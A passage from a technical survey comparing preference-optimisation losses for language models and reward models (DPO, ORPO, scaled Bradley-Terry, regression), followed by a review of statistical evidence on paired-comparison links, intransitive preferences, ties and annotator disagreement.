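Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the clearest difference in their results to something other than loss shape. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO penalise the gap between two scores. The other four methods contain terms that push each answer's score towards a level of its own. ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning), for instance, uses ORPO's log-odds score s but the penalty

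log(1 + exp(−s)) for the preferred answer, plus log(1 + exp(s)) for the rejected one

If the preferred answer scores 3 and the rejected answer scores 2, the single-answer loss is 2.18. Lowering both scores by 2.5 reduces it to 0.95, while a pairwise logistic loss stays at 0.31. Training can therefore reduce the single-answer loss by shifting both scores together, without widening the gap between them.

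On chat with the 8-billion-parameter model, every pairwise method beat every single-answer method. If the grouping made no difference, the chance that the four pairwise methods would all rank above the four single-answer methods is 1 in 70, or 0.014, because there are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four. The same order appeared with Mistral 7B and in the mathematics results at 14 billion parameters. It did not appear in the summarization results, and the chat results with the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed. Picking the best of many runs does not explain the gap, because on the Llama models the single-answer methods had at least as many runs as the pairwise ones.

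Several of these methods differ in more than one respect. Cal-DPO, for example, also includes a pairwise term. Comparisons that use the same score in both a pairwise and a single-answer loss give better evidence. With the log-odds score, the pairwise version (ORPO) reached 32.8 in mathematics at 14 billion parameters, and the single-answer version (ASFT) reached 30.8. With the score from AlphaPO, which applies a power function to the per-token probability, the pairwise version reached 31.6 and the single-answer version 29.2. At 7 billion parameters, the gaps shrank to less than a point.

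Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that single-answer losses use some of a model's capacity to shift the overall level of scores for each prompt. A large model on an easy task has capacity to spare, and a small model on a hard task can't learn the difficult pairs with either a single-answer or a pairwise loss, so the two losses would give different results only between these extremes. They tested the idea with tiny networks on synthetic data, and treat it as a hypothesis.

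Their claim that the definition of the score is secondary is too broad. The DPO score and the log-odds performed about equally well, but they also tested −β P_ref/P, the score that results from reversing the KL divergence in DPO's penalty. With the same pairwise logistic loss, it reached only 28.4 in mathematics at 14 billion parameters, 4.4 points below DPO and lower than most of the single-answer methods. It was tuned less, with one learning rate at that size, but earlier work had also found it weaker than DPO.

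The reference model mattered when the supervised stage was short. With 1% to 5% of the usual supervised data, DPO and IPO did better than the methods whose scores don't include a reference model. DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss again gave similar results, and the differences between methods followed the choice of score.

### What ORPO's results can be credited to

ORPO as published changes the score, drops the reference model and adds a fine-tuning term, all in a single stage starting from a base model, so we can't tell from its results which part caused them. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the parts separately with Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both stages. AlpacaEval 2 is another test with an AI judge, here with a correction for length.

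| Starting model | Preference training | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | none | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO as published | 14.8 | 8.4 |
| Supervised | ORPO as published | 13.4 | 7.7 |
| Supervised | ORPO without its fine-tuning term | 24.1 | 15.3 |
| Supervised | DPO | 23.4 | 17.5 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues used the same odds ratio in all three ORPO rows. Adding a separate supervised stage while keeping the fine-tuning term lowered both scores slightly. Dropping the term after that stage raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 10 points. They credit the improvement to the separate stage, but the term seems to have hindered the preference training, and the earlier stage probably made the term safe to remove.

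Multiplying the log-odds by a coefficient β gained another 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 in the main chat experiment and 7 points on the summaries. This gain comes from rescaling the gap, since the odds ratio is again the same. In mathematics, the best β was 0.001 for the smaller model and 0.005 for the larger one. At 0.005, even a log-odds gap of 10 gives a score gap of only 0.05, and the logistic curve is practically a straight line over that range. ORPO nevertheless did as well as DPO.

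The closest test of the odds ratio itself compares SimPO with ORPO without its fine-tuning term, since the two losses then differ only in the odds and in SimPO's margin. SimPO led by 1.4 points on the summaries and 0.6 on chat, and ORPO led by 0.7 and 1.3 points in mathematics. These results don't suggest that using odds consistently helps or hurts.

ORPO looks much worse in a June 2026 study, *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. Sinha, Garg and colleagues trained three small models on UltraFeedback with six methods and examined how the models' internal activations changed. They also ran MT-Bench, in which an AI judge scores answers out of 10.

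| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 5.41 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 |

A score of 2.12 means that the Llama model had largely stopped working, and the drop is far too large for a noisy judge to explain. But the settings were not comparable. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO and SimPO, and each method was run with only one set of hyperparameters, without a search for better ones. The Llama and Qwen models were already instruction-tuned, and ORPO's fine-tuning term further trained them to imitate UltraFeedback's preferred answers. DPO and SimPO have no such term. They may have changed the models very little, because their learning rate was low and they used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

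The learning rate may not fully explain the failure. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, it was at least five times the rates that Gorbatovski and colleagues used when ORPO started from a supervised model, but slightly below those they used when it started from a base model. LoRA usually tolerates higher rates than full training does, and SmolLM3 barely degraded under the same training. Running the fine-tuning term alone at the same rate would show whether the preference term contributed to the failure.

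The internal measurements are also inconclusive. Sinha and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish preferred from rejected answers using the model's activations, and suggest that ORPO's optimisation of odds may suppress useful features. On Qwen, the classifier's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 85.4% after ORPO and to 84.7% after DPO, but the DPO model's MT-Bench score did not drop.

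## Comparisons in training reward models, with and without graded labels

Gorbatovski and colleagues judged each loss by the text the trained model wrote. Researchers usually judge a reward model more narrowly, by how often it gives the better of two answers the higher score. This test ignores the spacing between scores, so a model that scores three answers 0, 1 and 2 does as well as one that scores them 0, 1 and 6. But the spacing affects the reinforcement learning that follows. With β at 1 and a reference model that picks each answer a third of the time, the best answer ends up with 67% of the probability in the first case and 99% in the second.

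An accuracy test therefore can't detect most differences between link functions. The choice of loss can still affect accuracy, because losses differ in which pairs produce the largest gradients and in how they rank answers that annotators disagree about.

### Eight losses on the same pairs

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared eight losses by training the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 for two passes over about 80,000 public preference pairs. The resulting models were tested on RewardBench, which has 2,985 comparisons in four categories and averages the four accuracies into an overall score. In the table, q is the predicted probability of the recorded choice, s_w and s_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and F is the logistic curve.

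| Loss | Penalty | RewardBench | Chat category | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −log q | 93.8 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
| Logistic with temperature | −log F(z/T) | 93.7 | 94.3 | 93.6 |
| Focal | −(1 − q)^γ log q | 93.6 | 94.3 | 93.4 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2 max(q − ½, 0))^γ log q | 93.4 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − z) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 93.0 |
| Tempered logarithm, t < 0 | (1 − q^(1−t))/(1 − t) | 92.9 | 96.4 | 91.8 |
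| Squared | (z − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 93.0 |
| Cross-entropy on single answers | −log F(s_w) − log(1 − F(s_l)) | 87.6 | 74.9 | 91.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the logistic loss is the best overall, but its lead depends on the chat category. In the other three categories, four of the losses are within 0.4 points of it on average, and the squared loss is 0.2 behind. With about 3,000 comparisons, each overall score has a sampling error of roughly half a point. Dividing every gap by T doesn't change which rankings the model can learn, since the model can multiply its scores by T. Yet chat accuracy in the temperature row moved by 1.5 points, which is another indication of the noise.

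Several of these losses also imply nearly the same assumption about people. The focal loss, borrowed from image recognition, gives less weight to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. With γ at 2, a common setting, its best gap is about 0.37 times the log-odds for every majority from 60% to 99%, so it is close to a rescaled logistic loss. The tempered logarithm and the hinge, by contrast, discard the size of the majority. The tempered logarithm's average loss is lowest when q is 0 or 1, so even a 51% majority pushes the gap towards infinity. Models trained with either loss still ranked answers almost as well as those trained with the logistic loss, as expected when a test measures only order.

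The data also contained little disagreement for the losses to handle. In nearly three quarters of the pairs, the two answers were the highest and lowest scoring of five rated by another reward model. Such labels are more consistent than individual human choices, and choosing pairs this way excludes most close calls.

The one large drop came from cross-entropy on single answers. This kind of loss also did worse than pairwise losses in some of Gorbatovski and colleagues' tests. It favours scoring the rejected answer to an easy prompt below the preferred answer to a hard one, even if the rejected answer is better.

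Changing the data mattered more than changing the pairwise loss. With the logistic loss, the same Gemma model scored 88.1 on RewardBench when trained on an older mixture of 700,000 pairs, 92.6 when trained on a newer pool of 378,000, and 93.8 when trained on the 80,000 that Liu and colleagues selected from that pool. They later removed about 5,000 pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench, and the score rose to 94.3. A high RewardBench score is weak evidence of high scores on other benchmarks, since the same model averages only 57.8 on the three others in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*.

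### Using the strength of a preference

Reward models since then have mostly kept the logistic curve and changed what surrounds it, often by using labels that record how much better an answer is. Meta had already collected such labels for *Llama 2* (2023), its family of open chat models. Annotators called the chosen answer significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta turned each grade into a margin m inside the logistic loss:

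−log F(z − m)

SimPO uses the same formula with one margin for all pairs. Meta tried a set of small margins, from 0 to 1, and a set of larger ones, from 0 to 3. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons that Meta's helpfulness model ranked correctly.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
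| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The average gain is half a point at most. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches, so even the full set would leave a sampling error of about 0.4 points in each average. The margin had a more visible effect on the spacing of the scores, splitting them into a high cluster and a low one. Larger margins widened the gap. An accuracy test would not show this shift, but Meta warned that reinforcement-learning algorithms can be sensitive to it.

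The scaled logistic loss puts the grade outside the logarithm instead:

−m log F(z)

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which multiplies each pair's logistic loss by m, where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This is equivalent to repeating a "much better" pair three times in the data. The link function stays logistic, and the grade only changes how much each pair counts. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) combines this idea with the focal loss and weights each pair by the square root of its strength, so a pair with three times the strength counts about 1.7 times as much.

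Bareilles and colleagues describe a family of generalised Bradley-Terry models in which the grade is part of the choice itself. The annotator reports a number c, which is positive if the first answer is better and larger if it is much better. Given a score gap z, the probability of reporting c is proportional to

g(c) exp(cz)

where g describes how the grades would be distributed if the two answers were equally good. Taking the negative logarithm gives the loss

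Φ(z) − cz

in which Φ(z) is the logarithm of the average of exp(cz) under g. If c can only be −1 or 1, with equal probability when the answers are tied, this is the ordinary logistic loss with a gap half as large. If g is a standard normal curve, Φ(z) is z²/2 and the loss becomes ½(z − c)², apart from a constant. This is a squared loss with the reported grade as its target, so it avoids the objection that IPO gives every pair the same target. If g is uniform between −1 and 1, Φ(z) is log(sinh(z)/z). In every version, the best gap depends only on the average grade.

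Regression needs no comparisons at all. Annotators rate each answer separately, and the reward model learns to predict the rating y:

(s_A − y_A)² + (s_B − y_B)²

For two answers to the same prompt, this equals

½[z − (y_A − y_B)]² + ½[(s_A + s_B) − (y_A + y_B)]²

The first term is a squared loss on the gap between the two scores, with the difference in ratings as its target. The second term fixes the overall level of the two scores, which pairwise losses do not determine. Unlike cross-entropy on single answers, regression has a label for that level, so a good answer to one prompt and a better answer to another can both get scores that match their ratings.

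### A slight and a strong preference under each loss

Suppose annotators mark one summary of the flatmate post "slightly better" than its rival, and one summary of another post "much better" than its rival. Suppose also that these grades are 1 and 3, and that the separate ratings differ by the same amounts. The first two columns of figures give the best gap when each pair has a single label. The last two give the best gap when a quarter of the annotators prefer the other summary to the same degree.

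| Loss | Slightly, one label | Much, one label | Slightly, 25% disagree | Much, 25% disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | infinite | infinite | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Logistic with margin | infinite | infinite | 1.78 | 3.70 |
| Scaled logistic | infinite | infinite | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Squared on the grade, or regression | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Generalised Bradley-Terry, uniform, grade divided by 3 | 1.07 | infinite | 0.51 | 1.80 |

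The scale differs from row to row, so the ratio of the two pairs' gaps is more informative than the size of either gap. With disagreement, that ratio is 1 for the logistic and scaled losses, 2.1 with the margin, 3 for the squared loss and 3.5 for the uniform model.

The scaled loss doesn't change the best gap when annotators on both sides feel equally strongly. Otherwise, the best gap is the logarithm of the total strength on one side divided by the total on the other. If three quarters of annotators call the second summary much better and the rest slightly prefer the first, scaling raises the best gap from 1.10 to 2.20.

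With one label per pair, the grade affects training under the margin and scaled losses only by changing the slope of the loss. At a gap of zero, the scaled loss is three times as steep for the "much better" pair as for the "slightly better" one. The margin loss is only 1.3 times as steep, because its slope can never exceed 1. In a short run, the grades therefore have much less effect under the margin loss.

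Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation for the margin's weakness. They suggest that a high loss on a pair the model already orders correctly could drive it away from the correct prediction. For a "much better" pair with a reward gap of 1, the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss. But the slope of the margin loss at that point still widens the gap, so training on the pair can't reverse its order and can only draw training away from other pairs.

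### One set of answers with two kinds of label

Wang and colleagues wanted to compare logistic training with regression on equal terms. The HelpSteer2 dataset already had ratings of two answers to each of about 10,000 prompts, so they added comparisons of the same answers, with three to five annotators for most pairs. After they removed pairs with strong disagreement or no clear winner, 6,766 pairs remained for training. All the models in the table started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, either directly or after regression on the helpfulness ratings.

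| Training | RewardBench, from Llama | RewardBench, after regression |
|---|---|---|
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | – |
| Regression, five ratings | 92.4 | – |
| Logistic | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Logistic with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled logistic | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The logistic and scaled rows isolate the value of the grades, since the pairs and the curve are the same. The grades added 1.2 points in one column and 1.0 in the other. The margin loss used the same grades and gained nothing from Llama and 0.3 after regression. Having richer labels was therefore not enough, and the way the loss used them mattered as well. (In DPO, the three logistic variants scored within 0.3 points of each other on ArenaHard.)

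The gain of about a point is not certain. Wang and colleagues tested several saved models from each run on RewardBench and reported the highest score, which adds to the sampling error of half a point. The plain logistic loss scored higher on reasoning, 97.9 against 96.0 for the scaled loss, but lower on safety and difficult chat comparisons. The scaled loss did better overall from both starting points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

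The scaled loss and regression differ by only 0.3 points when training begins from the same starting point, although one uses a logistic loss on comparisons and the other uses squared error on ratings. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that the type of training matters little as long as it uses all the information in the labels.

Two further tests used the same scaled loss with different labels. The regression model, which started at 93.0, scored 92.9 after training on pairs made from the old ratings and 93.7 after training on the new comparisons, so the comparisons contained information that the ratings did not. Adding back the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed lowered the score to 92.7, a drop as large as the gain from the grades.

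Regression and logistic reward models produce scores on very different scales. Regression scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, the range of the ratings. The best logistic model, after its weights were extrapolated, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7. An answer it scored at −15 was as likely to be preferred as rejected. Anyone who replaces one kind of reward model with the other in reinforcement learning would have to choose β again.

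### Forty base models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) found a much larger difference in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained each of 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, twice: once with the logistic loss on the HelpSteer2-Preference pairs and once by regression on the HelpSteer2 ratings. Regression did better for 37 of the 40 models. Its average RewardBench score was 75.6, compared with 62.6 for the logistic loss.

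Ahrabian and colleagues consider the comparison fair because both datasets contain the same answers, but the two kinds of training differed in much more than the curve:

| | Logistic | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | which answer is better | five ratings for each answer |
| Near-ties | removed | included |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 2 |
| Updates, at 64 examples each | about 105 | about 600 |
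| Final score | direct output | weighted sum of five outputs |

They chose the weights for the sum by searching for the combination that best predicted held-out comparisons. The regression models therefore used some information from preference labels as well as ratings, while the logistic models were trained without ratings or even the grades attached to their own pairs. This design cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the loss.

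The logistic loss can also produce much higher scores than it did here. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 68.7, while Liu and colleagues trained the same model with the same loss on their 80,000 pairs and reached 92.5. The 10-billion-parameter Falcon 3 scored 57.7, when guessing would give 50. About 105 updates, the first 20 at a reduced learning rate, may be too few for a small model to learn a new scoring layer from comparisons. Extra passes might not have helped, since Wang and colleagues found that the logistic loss led to overfitting after one pass over these pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues also report more overfitting and instability with the logistic loss.

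They suggest that the advantage of regression shrinks for stronger base models, which would explain why Wang and colleagues found almost none at 70 billion parameters. Their results support this only weakly. The gap was 10.4 points for Qwen2.5 7B, below the average of 13, but 15.8 for Gemma 2 9B, their best regression model, and 28.2 for the largest model. A safer conclusion is that ratings are easier to learn from when there are few comparisons and the model is small.

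### Reward models that predict a distribution

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, from February 2026, replaces the single score with a probability for each point on a rating scale. Let a_k be the probability that answer A deserves rating k, and b_k the same for B. The predicted probability that A beats B is

sum over k of a_k × (b_1 + b_2 + … + b_(k−1))

and the loss is minus its logarithm. This model has no link function in the sense used so far, because the result depends on two whole distributions instead of one gap. It can even represent a cycle. Suppose A is equally likely to deserve a rating of 2, 4 or 9, B a rating of 1, 6 or 8, and C a rating of 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each five times in nine. The advantage disappears if later training uses only the average rating, which is 5 for all three.

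On a pair with a single label, the loss still pushes the preferred answer towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom. The length of the scale limits the gap between them, but the gap measures the strength of the preference no better than an infinite logistic gap does. The paper therefore adds labels rating each answer as good, normal or bad, and trains the model to put its probability in the matching part of the scale.

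| Base model | RewardBench, preferences only | RewardBench, with quality labels | Other three benchmarks, preferences only | Other three benchmarks, with quality labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.8 | 86.2 | 64.6 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 89.3 | 87.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 91.3 | 88.9 | 68.5 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89.3 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 68.6 |

The quality labels lowered the RewardBench score for every model and raised the average on the other benchmarks by a modest 0.3 to 1.0 points. The paper treats the other benchmarks as more reliable because training data for many reward models overlaps with RewardBench.

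These results can't show whether the distribution itself is better than a logistic score. The closest logistic model in the paper's comparison, DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, has a different base model. It beats the 32-billion-parameter ordinal model on two of the four benchmarks and loses clearly on the other two.

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) computes the margin for each pair from the model's own probabilities for the two answers, so it needs no graded labels. It reports a 13% improvement over the ordinary logistic loss in ranking role-play answers, but it also adds a fine-tuning term and newly generated training pairs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the margin alone. *AdaJudge* (Miao and colleagues) kept the loss fixed and changed how an 8-billion-parameter model combines its internal states into a score. Accuracy on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, rose from 67.3% to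 71.1%, a larger gain than any pairwise loss achieved over the logistic loss in Skywork-Reward or HelpSteer2-Preference.

### How much comes from the labels and how much from the curve

The best estimate of the labels' effect comes from HelpSteer2-Preference, where using the grades as weights added about one point with the curve held fixed. The best estimate of the curve's effect comes from Skywork-Reward, where the labels were fixed. Replacing the logistic loss with the focal or hinge loss lowered the score by half a point or less, and replacing it with the squared loss lowered it by 1.5 points, nearly all in one category. No alternative curve improved the overall score. Regression works well with a squared curve, but its targets are ratings, so its results are better evidence for the ratings than for the curve. The 13-point advantage in the comparison of 40 models can't be attributed to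 either the labels or the curve, because the amount of training could account for much of it.

All these estimates concern the order of the scores. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) concludes that the margin also affects the language model trained afterwards, and the two clusters of scores in Llama 2 suggest how this might happen. Measuring this effect would require training reward models that differ only in the loss, running reinforcement learning on each with its own best β, and comparing the resulting language models. Neither Skywork-Reward nor HelpSteer2-Preference includes such a test.

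## What human judgements show about the shape of the link

Accuracy tests on reward models check only the order of the scores, so they can't show whether people's choices follow the logistic curve. Statisticians have studied this question since the 1950s using repeated paired comparisons. They have mostly found that the logistic and normal curves fit about equally well, and that the assumptions both curves share are a bigger concern than the choice between them.

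### Why the two curves are hard to tell apart

Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, devised a test of fit for Thurstone's normal model and applied it to the 1948 season of baseball's American League, in which each pair of the eight clubs played about 22 games. The model has only seven free score gaps to reproduce 28 win rates, so it could easily have failed, but it fitted well. If the model were exactly right, chance alone would produce a worse fit between 80% and 90% of the time.

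This is weak evidence for the normal curve, because all the fitted win rates lie between 50% and 75%. Multiplying the score gaps by 1.62 and switching to the logistic curve changes none of those rates by more than 0.2 percentage points, while each observed rate, based on 22 games per pair, has a standard error of about 11 points. Mosteller warned that the test would be "very poor at detecting deviations from normality", and regarded the normal assumption as mainly a computational convenience. The test is not very sensitive to other failures either. With three closely matched items and 48 judgements per pair, an inconsistency of 12.5 points in one of the rates raises the chance of rejecting the model only from 5% to 16%.

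Hal Stern's *Are all linear paired comparison models empirically equivalent?* (1992) uses a family of links that contains both the logistic and normal curves. In these models, two players score points at random, at rates set by their strengths, and the first to reach s points wins. Yamasaki explains that s = 1 gives the logistic link, and that as s grows, the link approaches the normal curve once we rescale the gaps. Stern fitted such models to several sports datasets and found almost identical fits.

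The reason is that the links give similar results when they combine two comparisons. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should beat C 90.0% of the time when s = 1, 90.5% when s = 2, and 91.1% in the normal limit. As s approaches zero, the figure falls only to 87.5%.

The next table shows how many judgements of A against C we need to tell the logistic curve from the normal one if we know the other two rates exactly, test at the 5% level and want an 80% chance of detecting a normal link.

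| A over B, and B over C | A over C, logistic | A over C, normal | Judgements of A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 735,000 |
| 75% | 90.0% | 91.1% | 5,300 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 1,550 |
| 95% | 99.72% | 99.95% | 2,900 |

The two curves differ noticeably only near certainty, which the normal curve approaches much faster. In the 90% row, the logistic curve predicts 12 dissenting judgements per thousand and the normal curve predicts 5. Moving even closer to certainty doesn't help, because dissent becomes so rare that we need more judgements to see any. Estimating the first two rates from equally large samples would increase the number of judgements needed by about a quarter in the 90% row and almost triple it in the 60% row.

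*Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin, 2024) and *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) likewise report little practical difference between links. For yes-or-no data in general, *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models* (Giles, 2016) reports a simulation study by Chen and Tsurumi in which standard criteria needed at least 1,000 observations to pick the right curve. None of the criteria worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common.

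The logistic and normal curves fit human judgements similarly well, but they are not interchangeable in training. A language model can reach a large gap by memorising a single label, even when measuring that gap in people would take a few thousand judgements of the pair. The human data give no reason to replace the logistic curve with the normal one, but they don't confirm the large gaps that the logistic loss assigns to near-unanimous pairs.

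### Choices that no score gap can explain

If most annotators prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, every link considered so far implies that the majority preferring A to C is at least as large as either of those majorities. This rule is called strong stochastic transitivity, and testing it requires at least three answers to the same prompt. Mosteller points out that a model can always fit two items perfectly. A dataset with one pair per prompt therefore can't show, within any prompt, that scores are the wrong way to describe its annotators' preferences.

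The best-known evidence of a violation comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1969 asked people to choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. The payoffs fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Some people tended to take the higher payoff when choosing between neighbouring gambles, apparently because the chances looked about the same. But they took the better chance of winning when choosing between the two extremes, so their choices formed a cycle.

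Tversky selected eight participants from eighteen because they seemed prone to choosing in cycles, and each made only 20 choices per pair. Iverson and Falmagne re-analysed the data in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight. In 2011, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober ran a similar experiment and found that most people's choices fitted a mixture of consistent rankings, as if each person's ranking varied from one occasion to the next. The experiments make it plausible that people sometimes choose in cycles but do not show that they often do.

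A mixture of consistent rankings can also produce a cycle of majorities, as with the three equal groups that ranked the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each answer beat the next by two to one. Consistent rankings cannot push all three majorities above that ratio at once, because at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can hold in any single ranking. Only a stronger cycle would show that some individual judgements were inconsistent.

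Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, represent such cycles by giving each answer a vector instead of a number. In two dimensions, the log-odds that one answer beats another are x₁y₂ − x₂y₁, where (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are the two vectors. Three vectors spaced evenly around a circle produce a cycle, and if their squared length is 0.80, each answer beats the next 67% of the time. If the second coordinate is the same for every answer, the log-odds are a multiple of the ordinary score gap. On a set of cyclic preferences that they assembled, their model was almost always right, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing. The test confirms that scores cannot represent cycles but does not measure how common cycles are among annotators.

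Scores can fail without any cycle when some pairs are easier to compare than others. If two summaries differ in a single sentence, a rater can see at once which is better. If they differ in length, tone and content, the same difference in quality is harder to judge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, allow for this by letting the errors on similar answers be correlated, so that they partly cancel. With normal errors of standard deviation σ for each answer and correlation ρ, the probability that A beats B is

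Φ( (u_A − u_B) / √(2σ² − 2ρσ²) )

Suppose σ is 1, A is better than B by 0.3, and B is better than C by 0.3. If A and B are near-copies with ρ = 0.9, and C resembles neither, then A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 58% of the time, and A beats C 66% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity fails because 66% is below 75%, even though every rater perceives the same scale of quality. A logistic loss would exaggerate the difference between the near-copies. If it were fitted to each pair separately, the best gap would be 1.09 between A and B and 0.34 between B and C.

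### Cycles in the choices of AI judges

Language models now make many of the choices in preference datasets, and the evidence against a single score is stronger for them. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave seven open models repeated choices between jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They used 50 items per task and presented every pair in both orders and with four different wordings.

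Chawla and colleagues tested whether any single increasing link, combined with sampling noise, could explain the violations of strong stochastic transitivity. They rejected this explanation for nearly every combination of model and task, and the violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

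A mixture of several Bradley-Terry models predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single one in most cases. What the components represent is less clear. In the population task, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the cities in one component and forty-first in another, which looks more like confusion about a fact than a difference in values. Correlated errors could also produce some of the apparent components. None of the tasks involved comparing two answers to a prompt, so the rate of violations in ordinary AI labelling could be higher or lower.

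### Ties

Many datasets either force raters to pick a winner or discard ties. Statisticians have long had models that keep ties, and *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) names two standard ones, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson. Each adds a parameter for how readily ties occur, but they differ in how they treat the comparisons that have a winner.

In the Rao-Kupper model, A wins with probability F(z − η), B wins with probability F(−z − η), and the rest are ties. SimPO uses the first expression, with η as the margin. When the gap z and η are both 1, A wins 50% of comparisons, B wins 12% and 38% are ties. Discarding the ties leaves A with 81% of the decisive comparisons, so the logistic loss estimates the gap as 1.43 instead of 1. Counting each tie as half a win for either side, as Fang and colleagues do, gives A 69% and a gap of 0.80. The Davidson model also makes ties most likely between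 equal answers, but it keeps the odds of A winning against B winning at exp(z), so discarding ties does not distort the estimated gap.

A designer who drops ties before applying the logistic loss makes an assumption about why raters call ties. If raters call a tie whenever the difference between two items falls below some threshold, as in the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties makes the remaining preferences look stronger than they are. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) treats "no preference" as the middle of a scale that runs from a strong preference for one item to a strong preference for the other. This scale keeps the information about ties and strength of preference that a forced choice discards.

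### Careless answers

Raters also misread an answer, lose concentration or click the wrong button. If they choose at random in a share α of comparisons and follow the link F in the others, the probability that A wins is

α/2 + (1 − α)F(z)

Chawla and colleagues take this formula from Jerdee and Newman's 2024 work on luck in games and use it for models that sometimes pick at random instead of judging the answers. With α at 10%, no answer can win more than 95% of the time, however much better it is. The formula also describes random label errors, since choosing at random in 10% of cases has the same effect as reversing 5% of the choices.

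The negative logarithm of this probability is a loss that allows for careless answers. When 75% of raters prefer A and α is 10%, the gap that minimizes this loss is 1.25, compared with 1.10 for the ordinary logistic loss. Label smoothing by 5%, the matching error rate, instead lowers the gap to 0.97. Both methods are sometimes called corrections for noise, but they are not interchangeable. The loss that allows for careless answers estimates what attentive raters would have chosen, whereas smoothing keeps the model from fitting the labels too closely.

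Allowing for lapses also shrinks the gradient from badly misordered pairs. With α at 10%, the gradient from a record at a gap of −5 is about a quarter of that at a gap of zero, whereas under the ordinary logistic loss it is twice as large as at zero. The best gap for a unanimous pair is still infinite, so regularisation is still needed.

Lapses make it even harder to identify the link from the tails. Suppose the true link is normal and raters answer at random 1.6% of the time. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A then beats C 98.8% of the time, as the logistic link predicts without lapses. Random answers in about one comparison in 60 can hide the difference between the two links, which would otherwise take 1,550 judgements to detect. Any estimate of the link near certainty therefore depends partly on how attentive the raters were.

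### How often annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets previously released with only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two answers in each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the difference between an annotator's two ratings served as the preference.

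| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Kappa is 0 when annotators agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On this scale, both reported values are low. The diverging pairs exclude those where annotators disagreed but had only slight preferences, so annotators disagreed more often than the table suggests.

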